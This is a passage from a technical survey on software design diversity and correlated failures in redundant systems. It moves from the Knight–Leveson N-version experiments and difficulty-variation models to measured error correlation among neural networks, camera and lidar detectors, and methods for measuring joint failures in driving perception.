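Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate. They cited their own experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code, which is a poor measure of how often programs fail together. They found no sign that the group had tested for independence. They could also cite a replication by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which tested 20 versions, written with a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to Eckhardt's group.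 The replication seems to settle the objection about method, though all these experiments used small programs.

The experiment is sometimes taken as proof that N-version programming does not work, which Knight and Leveson never concluded. Their programs had an average failure probability of 0.0007, and votes among three of them reduced it to 0.00004. Independent failures would have reduced it to about 0.000001. So the vote helped a lot, but left roughly forty times as many failures as the usual calculation would have promised. (Votes among programs written by language models also realise less than half of the gain expected under independence, as Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*.)

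Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some three-version systems from the experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also report that Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing's reason was that keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps protect against errors in the requirements.

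### Difficulty that varies from input to input

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest and got similar answers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show mathematically why this shared difficulty is enough to make failures dependent.

Imagine all the versions that a development process could produce, each with some probability. Let $\theta(x)$, the difficulty of input $x$, be the probability that a version drawn from this population fails on $x$. Two separately developed versions are two independent draws, so the probability that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. In use, however, the input is random as well. Averaging over inputs $X$ gives

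$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, so that a version fails on them half the time, and that on the rest it fails 0.1% of the time. The average failure probability is

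$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00599,$$

and independence would predict joint failure with probability $0.00599^2 \approx 0.000036$. The actual probability is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0025,$$

which is about 70 times as high. The reason is that a failure is evidence about the input. Once one version has failed, the probability that the input is a hard one rises from 1% to 83%, and the probability that the second version also fails rises from 0.6% to 42%.

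Here, a majority vote among three versions reduces the total error only from 0.6% to 0.5%. The vote removes almost all errors on easy inputs but is still wrong half the time on hard ones, so adding more versions would not bring the total below 0.5%.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out a milder case, in which no input makes more than 10% of versions fail and the average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

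Even with the perfect isolation between teams that the model assumes, their versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Stricter isolation can't remove the part of this dependence that comes from the problem itself. But the formula gives only an average over all the pairs the process might produce. A particular pair may fail on entirely separate inputs or on exactly the same ones, so engineers still have to measure the pair they have built.

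### Methods that find different inputs difficult

Suppose that the teams must work in different ways, for example with different algorithms. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each development method its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method $A$ and the other from method $B$, then

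$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\big).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for $A$ tend to be easy for $B$, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The numbers from the previous example show how demanding this is. Let 1% of inputs be hard for each method, with the same failure probabilities as before, and vary the overlap:

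| Share of each method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Probability that both fail | Relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 70 times |
| 10% | 0.026% | 7 times |
| 1% | 0.0036% | equal |
| 0% | 0.0011% | 0.3 times |

Even if the methods share only a tenth of their hard inputs, they fail together seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. To fail together less often than independent methods would, they must share fewer hard inputs than expected by chance, which here means less than 1% of them. A handful of inputs that are hard for every method, such as a pedestrian in thick fog, is enough to prevent this.

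Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project, since that would take many versions from each method. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems on which lives depend, experiments cannot justify even the weaker assumption of independence, because the required failure rates are too low.

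Using different methods is still useful when the covariance is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a mixed pair fails together no more often, on average, than the worse of the two unmixed pairs, $AA$ or $BB$. The mixed pair may fail together more often than the better unmixed pair, so a much weaker second method can make the system worse even if it is very different from the first.

### What trained networks have in common

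The model applies easily to neural networks. The training recipe takes the place of the development process, and each training run, with its own random starting parameters, draws one version from the population. The difficulty of an image is the share of runs that get it wrong. Littlewood and colleagues regard this as practically impossible to estimate for conventional software, because nobody can pay hundreds of teams to write the same program. An engineer can estimate it for networks, at least for images in a test set, by training the same design many times and counting the runs that get each image wrong.

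Some images are difficult because they contain too little information. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 17 pixels high at a distance of 100 metres. If someone is standing behind a parked van, only their head may be visible. A second network given the same image has no more pixels to work with.

Other images are difficult because of the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian in reflective strips, every network trained on that data set has to classify such a figure without a matching example. A labelling rule can also cause shared errors. If annotators never marked people on scooters as pedestrians, all the networks learn to ignore them, and further training runs repeat the mistake.

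Label errors in the test set can make networks appear to fail together when both were right. Suppose two networks each appear to be wrong on 1% of test images, and for both, a fifth of these apparent errors come from the same mislabeled images. Even if their true errors are independent, the networks will appear to fail together about 21 times as often as they would if all their apparent errors were independent. Before drawing conclusions from joint failures, an engineer should therefore look at the images, starting with those on which both networks gave the same "wrong" answer.

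Networks may also share parts. Many begin as copies of one pretrained network, which has learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs, and engineers then adapt each copy to the task. Such versions are no longer independent draws, even for a fixed image. If $\theta_c(x)$ is the difficulty of image $x$ for networks built on component $c$, and $c$ is itself a random choice, the probability that both fail on $x$ is

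$$E_c[\theta_c(x)^2] = \theta(x)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_c(\theta_c(x)).$$

The shared component adds to the dependence between failures that varying input difficulty already causes. The same formula holds if $c$ is a shared training set. Human teams that write separate programs also face varying difficulty, but they mostly avoid the dependence that comes from sharing a component or training set.

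### How often vision networks share errors

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 networks trained on ImageNet, in all 2,145 possible pairs. They counted how often two networks were both right or both wrong on an image. As a baseline, they took networks with the same error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ but independent errors, which would agree in this sense with probability

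$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2).$$

Agreement averaged 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if the networks erred independently. If two networks each have the average accuracy of 75.6%, an agreement of 0.85 means that both are wrong on about 17% of images, compared with 6% under independence. That is nearly 3 times as many shared errors, and the maximum possible ratio at this accuracy is about 4. Mania and colleagues attribute the similarity to common assumptions, past experience and standard practices.

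*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measures how often, in pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet networks, the less accurate network is right where the more accurate one is wrong. This happens less often as the gap in accuracy grows. As with Doran and Reif's two digit-reading networks, this limits how many of a large network's errors a small one can correct.

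Raw agreement is hard to compare across studies because accurate networks agree on most images anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same baseline as in Mania and colleagues' study. A value of 0 means as much agreement as independent errors would give, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images. If two versions have equal error rates, $\kappa$ equals the failure correlation $\rho$.

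Geirhos and colleagues showed sixteen ImageNet networks and human observers three kinds of altered pictures: line drawings, black silhouettes, and photographs with the texture of another object, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. On all three, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, regardless of the networks' architecture.

More recent evidence comes from *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), in which Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained five networks to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion in medical images. They tested every image on networks that had not been trained on it. All five networks were wrong on 823 images. For comparison, they randomly shuffled each network's errors across the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors fixed. After shuffling, all five were usually wrong on between 0 and 3 images.

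The shuffling shows that the errors are dependent but doesn't explain why. All five networks had the same pretraining on ImageNet and learned from the same skin images, and three were variants of one design. Wrong labels are probably not the main cause, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels that Cino and colleagues could trace for the difficult images. Image quality explains part of the problem, because blurred pictures were more common among the difficult images.

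Shared errors may also be more likely to persist when an image changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examines whether vision models keep their wrong answers after such a change. In one of two sets of tests, models kept 61% of the wrong answers that at least three quarters of the other models had also given, but 27% of those that at most a quarter had given. In the other set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The study has no baseline for independent errors and doesn't control for the models' confidence, so it doesn't establish whether agreement itself matters. Its results suggest that running the networks again on a slightly altered image would be less likely to remove shared errors than individual ones.

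Separately trained models can give the same wrong answer even when all of them are highly confident. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six images on which this happened with three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The study chose the images for this reason, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Running one model several times is an even weaker form of redundancy. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models each tried three times to follow tangled paths in 300 images and report a sequence of colours. Kappa between runs of the same model, again relative to chance agreement at the same accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, although a great many wrong sequences were possible.

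### People as a comparison

Comparing networks with people helps to separate images that are difficult for both from images that are difficult only for networks. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests with line drawings and swapped textures, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Later vision models seem to share more errors with people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45 for various models on distorted images, where 0 is chance. But in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's errors on distorted images still matched other people's errors more closely than almost any model's errors did.

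The results were different for the skin images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, looked at 80 of the images that all five networks had got right and 190 that all five had got wrong. Their diagnoses were correct for 66% of the first group but only 30% of the second, and they also agreed less with one another on the second group.

These findings are compatible if the errors have different causes. A silhouette or line drawing still shows the object's shape, which people use and the networks apparently did not. A blurred photograph of a lesion partly covered by hair lacks the information needed to identify the lesion, so experts fail too. A version that relies on other features of the image could correct the errors on silhouettes and line drawings. For a blurred or hidden object, the system needs a better image or a measurement from another sensor.

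## Choosing what to make different

An engineer can make a second version differ from the first in its starting weights, architecture, training data, training goal, viewpoint, type of sensor or algorithmic principle. These options are listed roughly from least to most expensive.

Much of the direct evidence on the cheaper options comes from the University of Wuppertal, where Gottschalk and colleagues measured the failure correlation ρ between networks that differed in various ways. The networks were small, mostly with two or three convolutional layers, and learned toy tasks such as reading single letters, so the absolute values of ρ are a poor guide to those for a pedestrian detector in a car. The comparisons between options are more useful, though they may not carry over either.

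### New starting weights or a new architecture

A second run of the same training recipe starts from different random weights and produces a somewhat different network. This requires only additional computing time. The two networks still share their training images, labels and architecture, and they receive the same camera image.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each pair of networks, they either kept or changed the training images, the architecture and the formula for drawing the random starting weights. They repeated every combination ten times and averaged the results:

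| Difference between the two networks | ρ, EMNIST | Average accuracy, EMNIST | ρ, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw only | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Formula for starting weights | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.74 | 72.2% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

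An exact copy would have ρ = 1, so a new random draw does make some difference. To see how much, suppose that both networks have the same failure probability $p$. The definition of ρ then gives

$$p_{12} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

On the letters, each network was wrong on 8.8% of images and both were wrong on about 6.5%. The second network was therefore right on about a quarter of the images that the first got wrong. Changing the architecture or the formula for the starting weights did not improve on this.

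The result for architecture may not mean much, because the second design differed from the first by only one extra layer. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied a wider range of designs among 82 ImageNet models. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models of similar accuracy and counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. This count was lowest when the second model was a retrained ResNet-50. It was higher with different training settings, higher still with different architectures, and highest with different training objectives or data sets. A very different architecture thus seems to help somewhat, but less than a different objective or data set.

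A new architecture also takes time to design and tune, and it may be less accurate than the first. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues built more than a thousand ensembles of four networks from existing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. Stronger members helped far more, even though the strongest networks made very similar predictions. An engineer who picks a weaker network because it is different will therefore usually lose accuracy. The study did not count joint failures, so it does not show whether the weaker network would be the better backup.

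### Separate training data

Training the networks on separate images was the only change in the Wuppertal table that noticeably lowered ρ. Gottschalk and colleagues split the data set in half and trained one network on each half. This lowered ρ from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10.

But average accuracy fell too, which cancelled the benefit. By the formula above, both networks were still wrong on about 6.5% of the letters. On CIFAR-10, joint failures rose from about 22% of images to about 26%. The correlation fell because the networks made more errors that they did not share, while the shared errors remained.

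It isn't clear why accuracy fell. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the images to make the comparison fair, so two networks trained on different halves should on average be as accurate as two trained on the same half. Perhaps the networks with separate images had less data after all. If so, part of the fall in ρ may reflect weaker training.

Splitting one data set is a poor way to obtain different data. Earlier research cited by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that ensembles of networks trained on random subsets did no better than one network trained on all the data. Random halves also share the gaps of the full set, such as a lack of pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

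Training the models on independently collected data can help much more. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined ResNet-50, which labelled 76.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, with ALIGN, which reached 75.5%. ALIGN had learned to match pictures with text from a separate, much larger collection. Together they reached 83.4%, with over a quarter fewer errors than ResNet-50 alone. When only one of two networks trained this differently labelled an image correctly, it also tended to be the more confident one, so averaging their outputs often picked the correct answer. A small version of CLIP, another model that learned from pictures and text, was better than ResNet-50 at recognising man-made objects but worse at animals and other natural subjects.

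Even a much weaker model could help if its training was different enough. Adding a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. This qualifies the earlier finding that weak networks rarely correct strong ones, which came from networks with much more similar training. Many of these experiments changed both the data set and the training objective, so they can't fully separate the two effects.

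The cost is in collecting and labelling the second data set. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one road image by hand costs between about €0.80 and €22.50, depending on the level of detail and the labellers' wages. At those rates, labelling 100,000 images would cost between €80,000 and €2.25 million. Labelling teams that follow the same instructions will still repeat any mistake in those instructions, and both networks still depend on what the camera captured.

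### A penalty for shared errors

Instead of hoping that different data leads to different errors, engineers can train two networks together and penalise them for making the same error. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the labels that the networks choose for an image whose correct label is $y$, and let $q_i(\ell)$ be the probability that network $i$ gives to label $\ell$. The penalty that Gottschalk and colleagues used is, for one image,

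$$J = -\mathbf{1}[h_1 \neq y]\,\ln\big(1 - q_2(h_1)\big) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[h_2 \neq y]\,\ln\big(1 - q_1(h_2)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first network misreads a "G" as a "Q". The first term is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 if the second network gives "Q" a probability of 0.9, but about 0.1 if it gives "Q" a probability of 0.1. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus λ times the average penalty, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on avoiding errors the networks share.

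On the letters, a moderate penalty, with λ around 7.5, lowered ρ to about 0.5 and reduced the networks' average accuracy only slightly. Joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%.

Gottschalk and colleagues define joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy after adding the networks' outputs. The 93.5% figure fits the first definition better, because both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of images without the penalty, whereas adding two networks' outputs gave only about 92% accuracy in a related experiment. So the gain is probably a reduction in joint failures from about 6.5% to somewhat under 6%, and a system that adds outputs may not benefit from it.

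A stronger penalty did harm. At λ = 200, ρ was below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped to roughly 72%. Two networks that each fail on 28% of images would both fail on 7.8% of them even if their failures were independent, which is more than the 6.5% on which both failed without any penalty.

With five networks, the damage was very uneven. The table gives averages over 30 runs on the letters:

| | Trained separately | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
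|---|---|---|---|
| Average ρ | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of the five networks | 91% each | 85–91% | 39–91% |
| At least one network right | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| At least three right | 92% | 90% | 64% |
| Sum of all outputs right | 92% | 92% | 90% |

At λ = 100, one network still read 91% of letters correctly, while the others fell to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%. The best network kept the sum of outputs fairly accurate, but the others would often have outvoted it under majority rule. Even at λ = 10, all five networks were wrong on about 3% of letters. If five networks with 91% accuracy failed independently, they would all be wrong on about six letters in a million.

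The weak networks also tended to fail on the same letters, possibly because the penalty applies only when networks favour the same wrong label. If one network misreads a "G" as a "Q" and another misreads it as a "C", the penalty is very small even though both are wrong.

To see which errors the penalty separates, Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group of letters, a penalty with λ = 7.5 cut ρ from 0.44 to 0.07. In the most confident groups, ρ stayed at or near 1, so the networks shared nearly all of the few errors there. Some of these may be wrong labels or illegible letters. Any real errors among them are the most troublesome kind, because they can't be detected from either network's confidence.

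Other training goals did not solve the problem. Some made training hard to control. One penalised the correlation directly and pushed it below zero, but improved the ensemble less than the penalty described here.

### Why training for diversity can backfire

Rewarding differences between an ensemble's members during training seems to work less well for large networks than for small ones. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles with a reward or a penalty for differences between the members' predictions, using four measures of difference and several image collections. Rewarding differences improved accuracy in 73% of the 86 cases with small networks. It reduced accuracy in 61% of the 134 cases with large networks and had no significant effect in another 29%. On ImageNet, three medium-sized networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a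 strong one.

Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks already get most images right with high confidence. If four networks all give the correct label a probability near 1, making their predictions differ means making at least one of them worse. The reward can't be limited to images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, because nobody knows in advance which new images those are. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most, and found that ordinary training would have got most of them right.

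Two further results support this. Large networks that predict numbers could still benefit from being rewarded for differing, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Penalising differences goes against the usual theory of ensembles, but it left accuracy the same or better in 74% of the cases with large networks.

A related method drops the separate training goals and trains the networks only on the error of their combined output, which is what the system will be judged on. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that this did worse than separate training for all eight types of ImageNet ensemble they tried. Accuracy was lower by between about 4 percentage points (68.9% instead of 73.1%) and almost 14 (42.7% instead of 56.3%).

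The ambiguity decomposition helps explain why. The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their spread, so training on the ensemble's error rewards spread. If a pedestrian is 9 metres away, two networks that predict 4 and 14 metres have the same perfect average as two that both predict 9. In what Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion, the networks shift their outputs in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel on the training examples but cancel less well on new images.

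Collusion is even worse for redundancy than for accuracy. If the network that predicts 4 metres stops working, the system is left with a prediction of 14 metres. Neither network solves the task alone, so neither can back up the other. Engineers who train networks together should test each one separately as well as in combination.

### Another viewpoint

A second camera in another position gives the second version its own input. This requires buying and mounting the camera and calibrating it (determining exactly where it is and where it points).

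Gottschalk and colleagues imitated several viewpoints using 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional shapes. They rotated the shapes to five angles, flattened each view into a picture and trained one network per angle. The average ρ was about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for networks that had read the same letters.

However, the individual networks were much weaker, with accuracies between 70% and 82%. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, roughly thirty times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Summing their outputs gave 89% accuracy, seven points better than the best single network, so the different views did help. The penalty for shared errors brought no further gain.

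This comparison can't show how much of the fall in ρ was due to viewpoint, because the digits and the letters are different tasks and the networks for the digits had fewer training examples. Gottschalk and colleagues report no group of networks that saw the digits from a single angle, which would have been the natural baseline. They note that even a correlation this low would reduce the test data needed for a redundant system by at most a factor of ten.

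On a real car, all cameras are close together. Suppose the edge of a parked van is 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian stands 2 metres beyond it. Moving the camera 30 centimetres to the side uncovers only 6 more centimetres of the scene at the pedestrian's distance:

$$0.3 \times \frac{2}{10} = 0.06 \text{ m}.$$

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) found that, in a driving simulator, adding a second camera 30 centimetres away corrected fewer of a detector's errors than adding a second detection network. A second camera does protect against a broken sensor or a dirty lens, but darkness, glare and fog affect both cameras. If the two images go to copies of one network, both copies also have the same learned mistakes.

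### Another type of sensor

Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they do not need daylight. Adding them also makes how hard an object is to detect depend less on how it looks in a photograph. However, each extra sensor adds hardware, calibration and usually another labelled data set, since a network for camera images cannot process lidar points. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), distance affected pedestrian detection more for camera detectors than for lidar detectors, which were more sensitive to other properties, including the pedestrian's speed and size.

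Measurements of how often modern detectors with different real sensors fail together are scarce. One of the few comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their percentages are enough to calculate ρ:

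| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

For pedestrians at all distances, ρ was about 0.31, and both detectors missed 37% of them. These pedestrians include people who are far away or largely hidden, and a detection counts as a miss if its box is too far from the true position, so such a car would not necessarily overlook a third of the pedestrians in its path. Camera detectors have to estimate distance from a flat picture, so misplaced boxes probably account for many of their misses.

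The overall ρ of 0.40 is partly an effect of distance, which makes objects harder for both sensors to detect. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most dangerous, ρ was only 0.16. Even at that range, the detectors failed together almost twice as often as independent detectors would have.

The two sensors also had different weaknesses. The camera detected the object and the lidar missed it for 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because small objects reflect few lidar pulses. The table does not show how much of the benefit comes from using two different sensors, since Cao and colleagues did not test a pair of camera detectors for comparison. Their results also depend on the detectors they chose, and they did not analyse weather, lighting or false alarms.

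Weather is the most obvious remaining shared cause of failure. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded camera, lidar and radar signals in controlled rain and fog because these conditions can reduce the performance of all three. According to the model in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), fog weakens lidar much more than radar, while rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar. Radar is therefore a more useful partner for lidar in fog than in rain. However, these results describe signals and do not show how often detectors miss the same pedestrians.

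Other causes can also affect several sensors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, group faults in cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. Dust can degrade both, and vibration can move a sensor out of alignment with the rest. If the sensors' clocks are out of sync, correct measurements of one object from two channels may appear to be of different objects. Possenti and colleagues know of no systematic catalogue of how simultaneous faults interact. They have released software that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data, which could help engineers test several versions under one shared cause.

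A second sensor provides redundancy only if some version can work without the first. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested networks that combined lidar and camera data internally. When all lidar points were missing, the networks detected nothing, although the cameras still worked. Newer designs aim to tolerate a missing sensor, but they still need to be tested with a sensor missing.

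Adding an input can make a combined network worse. In *RAF* (2026), adding a camera to networks that already used lidar and radar consistently improved detection in normal weather. In bad weather, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, probably because rain or snow had obscured the images. With separate versions and the "any version" rule, a bad camera image could add false alarms but not erase a pedestrian that the lidar version had found.

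### Another algorithmic principle

Two versions can also reach the answer by different reasoning. One network might recognise a car by its appearance, while another program finds it by triangulation. Two cameras at a distance $B$ from each other see an object at slightly different places in their images. If this offset is $d$ pixels and the focal length is $f$ pixels, the object's distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

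The program calculates the distance to many points and reports any group of them that rises above the road. It needs no examples of cars or pedestrians, so gaps in the training data and mistakes in the labels do not affect it. It could still detect a pedestrian whose reflective strips confuse a network, because the pedestrian is a solid object at a measurable distance.

Triangulation has its own weaknesses. Its error grows with distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away has an offset of 15 pixels between the two images, and an error of half a pixel puts it between 19.4 and 20.7 metres. At 100 metres, the offset is only 3 pixels, and the same error gives anything from 86 to 120 metres. Triangulation is also less reliable on plain surfaces, where points in the two images are hard to match. And it does not distinguish a pedestrian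 from a litter bin, so it may cause needless braking.

The geometric calculation also needs both cameras to work. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and found that a fault in one of two cameras severely affected two networks that rely on image pairs. If the appearance network shares one of the cameras, a dirty lens on that camera can disable both versions at once. A third camera would avoid this, but darkness, fog and parked vans would still affect both versions. Replacing the geometric calculation with a trained network would bring back the dependence on training data.

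Combining appearance-based detection with triangulation is probably the most expensive option to develop, because engineers have to build and maintain two quite different programs. It is also the hardest to judge, because figures for how often the two methods miss the same objects are difficult to find. The case for combining them therefore rests mainly on the argument that different things are hard for each.

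### The options compared

| What differs | Measured effect | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | ρ of 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 on CIFAR-10 | Training data, labels, architecture, camera image |
| Architecture | No change in ρ from one extra layer; slight accuracy gains from mixing larger networks | Training data, labels, camera image |
| Training data | ρ of 0.58 and 0.66 with separate halves, but no fewer joint failures; larger accuracy gains with independently collected data and another training objective | Common gaps in the data, labelling rules, camera image |
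| Penalty for shared errors | ρ of about 0.5 and almost one point fewer joint failures at moderate strength; some networks collapse at high strength | Training data, labels, camera image, most confident errors |
| Viewpoint | ρ of about 0.25 on 3D-MNIST, with much weaker networks | Light, weather, most hidden objects, often the training data |
| Sensor type | ρ of about 0.40 between real camera and lidar detectors, and 0.16 within 10 metres | Distance, hidden objects, some weather, heat, vibration, timing faults |
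| Algorithmic principle | No figures for joint failures | Light, weather, hidden objects, any shared camera |

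## Measuring how far versions cover each other's errors

Published values of ρ were measured on other engineers' networks and other images, so an engineer who has built two versions has to run both on the same labelled test data, which neither was trained on, and count how often they fail together.

### What counts as a failure

For a detector, the engineer can count failures by image or by object, and the choice affects how much the versions' failures appear to overlap. Suppose a street scene contains ten pedestrians, and version A misses only the leftmost while version B misses only the rightmost. Both versions failed if the engineer counts by image, but they share no failure if the engineer counts by object. A system that accepts a detection from either version finds all ten people.

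To count by object, the engineer can use the usual matching rule, with an overlap ratio of one half. *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor to recognise when a detector is missing something, uses this rule instead of the more common mean average precision (mAP), because averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. (mAP is a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed detections and false alarms over a range of confidence thresholds.)

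Missed detections and false alarms need separate counts because the "any version" rule reduces misses but adds false alarms. For misses, the table has one entry per labelled object. Nobody can list all the objects that are not there, so for false alarms the engineer can instead count the shared ones per hour or per kilometre of driving.

A table of joint misses can only include objects that someone labelled. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four standard image collections. In KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, they found 60% more objects than were originally labelled. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or in crowds, and some were in regions that KITTI's creators had deliberately left out. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of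 the original number.

If a cyclist is unlabelled and both versions miss him, the engineer doesn't count the joint failure. If both find him, the engineer counts a shared false alarm even though both were right. Checking the shared false alarms by eye corrects the second error but not the first. Relabelling the data helps with both, but even the new KITTI labels lacked about 12% of the visible objects in a sample that experts checked.

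### One table, several statistics

Suppose that A fails on 200 of 10,000 images, B fails on 300, and both fail on 120. These three numbers determine the rest of the table:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,620 | 180 | 9,800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

If the failures were independent, both versions would fail on about 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 images. They fail together 20 times as often. The failure correlation is

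$$\rho = \frac{0.012 - 0.02 \times 0.03}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}} \approx 0.48.$$

For an engineer who wants B as a backup for A, a more direct measure is how often B fails when A does. B fails on 120 of the 200 images where A fails, or 60%, although it fails on only 3% of all images. A fails on 40% of the images where B fails.

Coverage is the share of images that at least one version gets right, here 98.8%. Certainty is the share that both get right, 96.2%. The difference, 2.6%, is the share that exactly one version gets right, and on those images the system's answer depends on the voting rule. If the system picked a version at random whenever the two disagreed, it would be right on 97.5% of images, less than the 98% that A achieves alone. So B improves the answers only if the system has some way to tell which version is more likely to be right. Otherwise, B can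 still be useful if the system can respond safely to a disagreement, for instance by slowing down.

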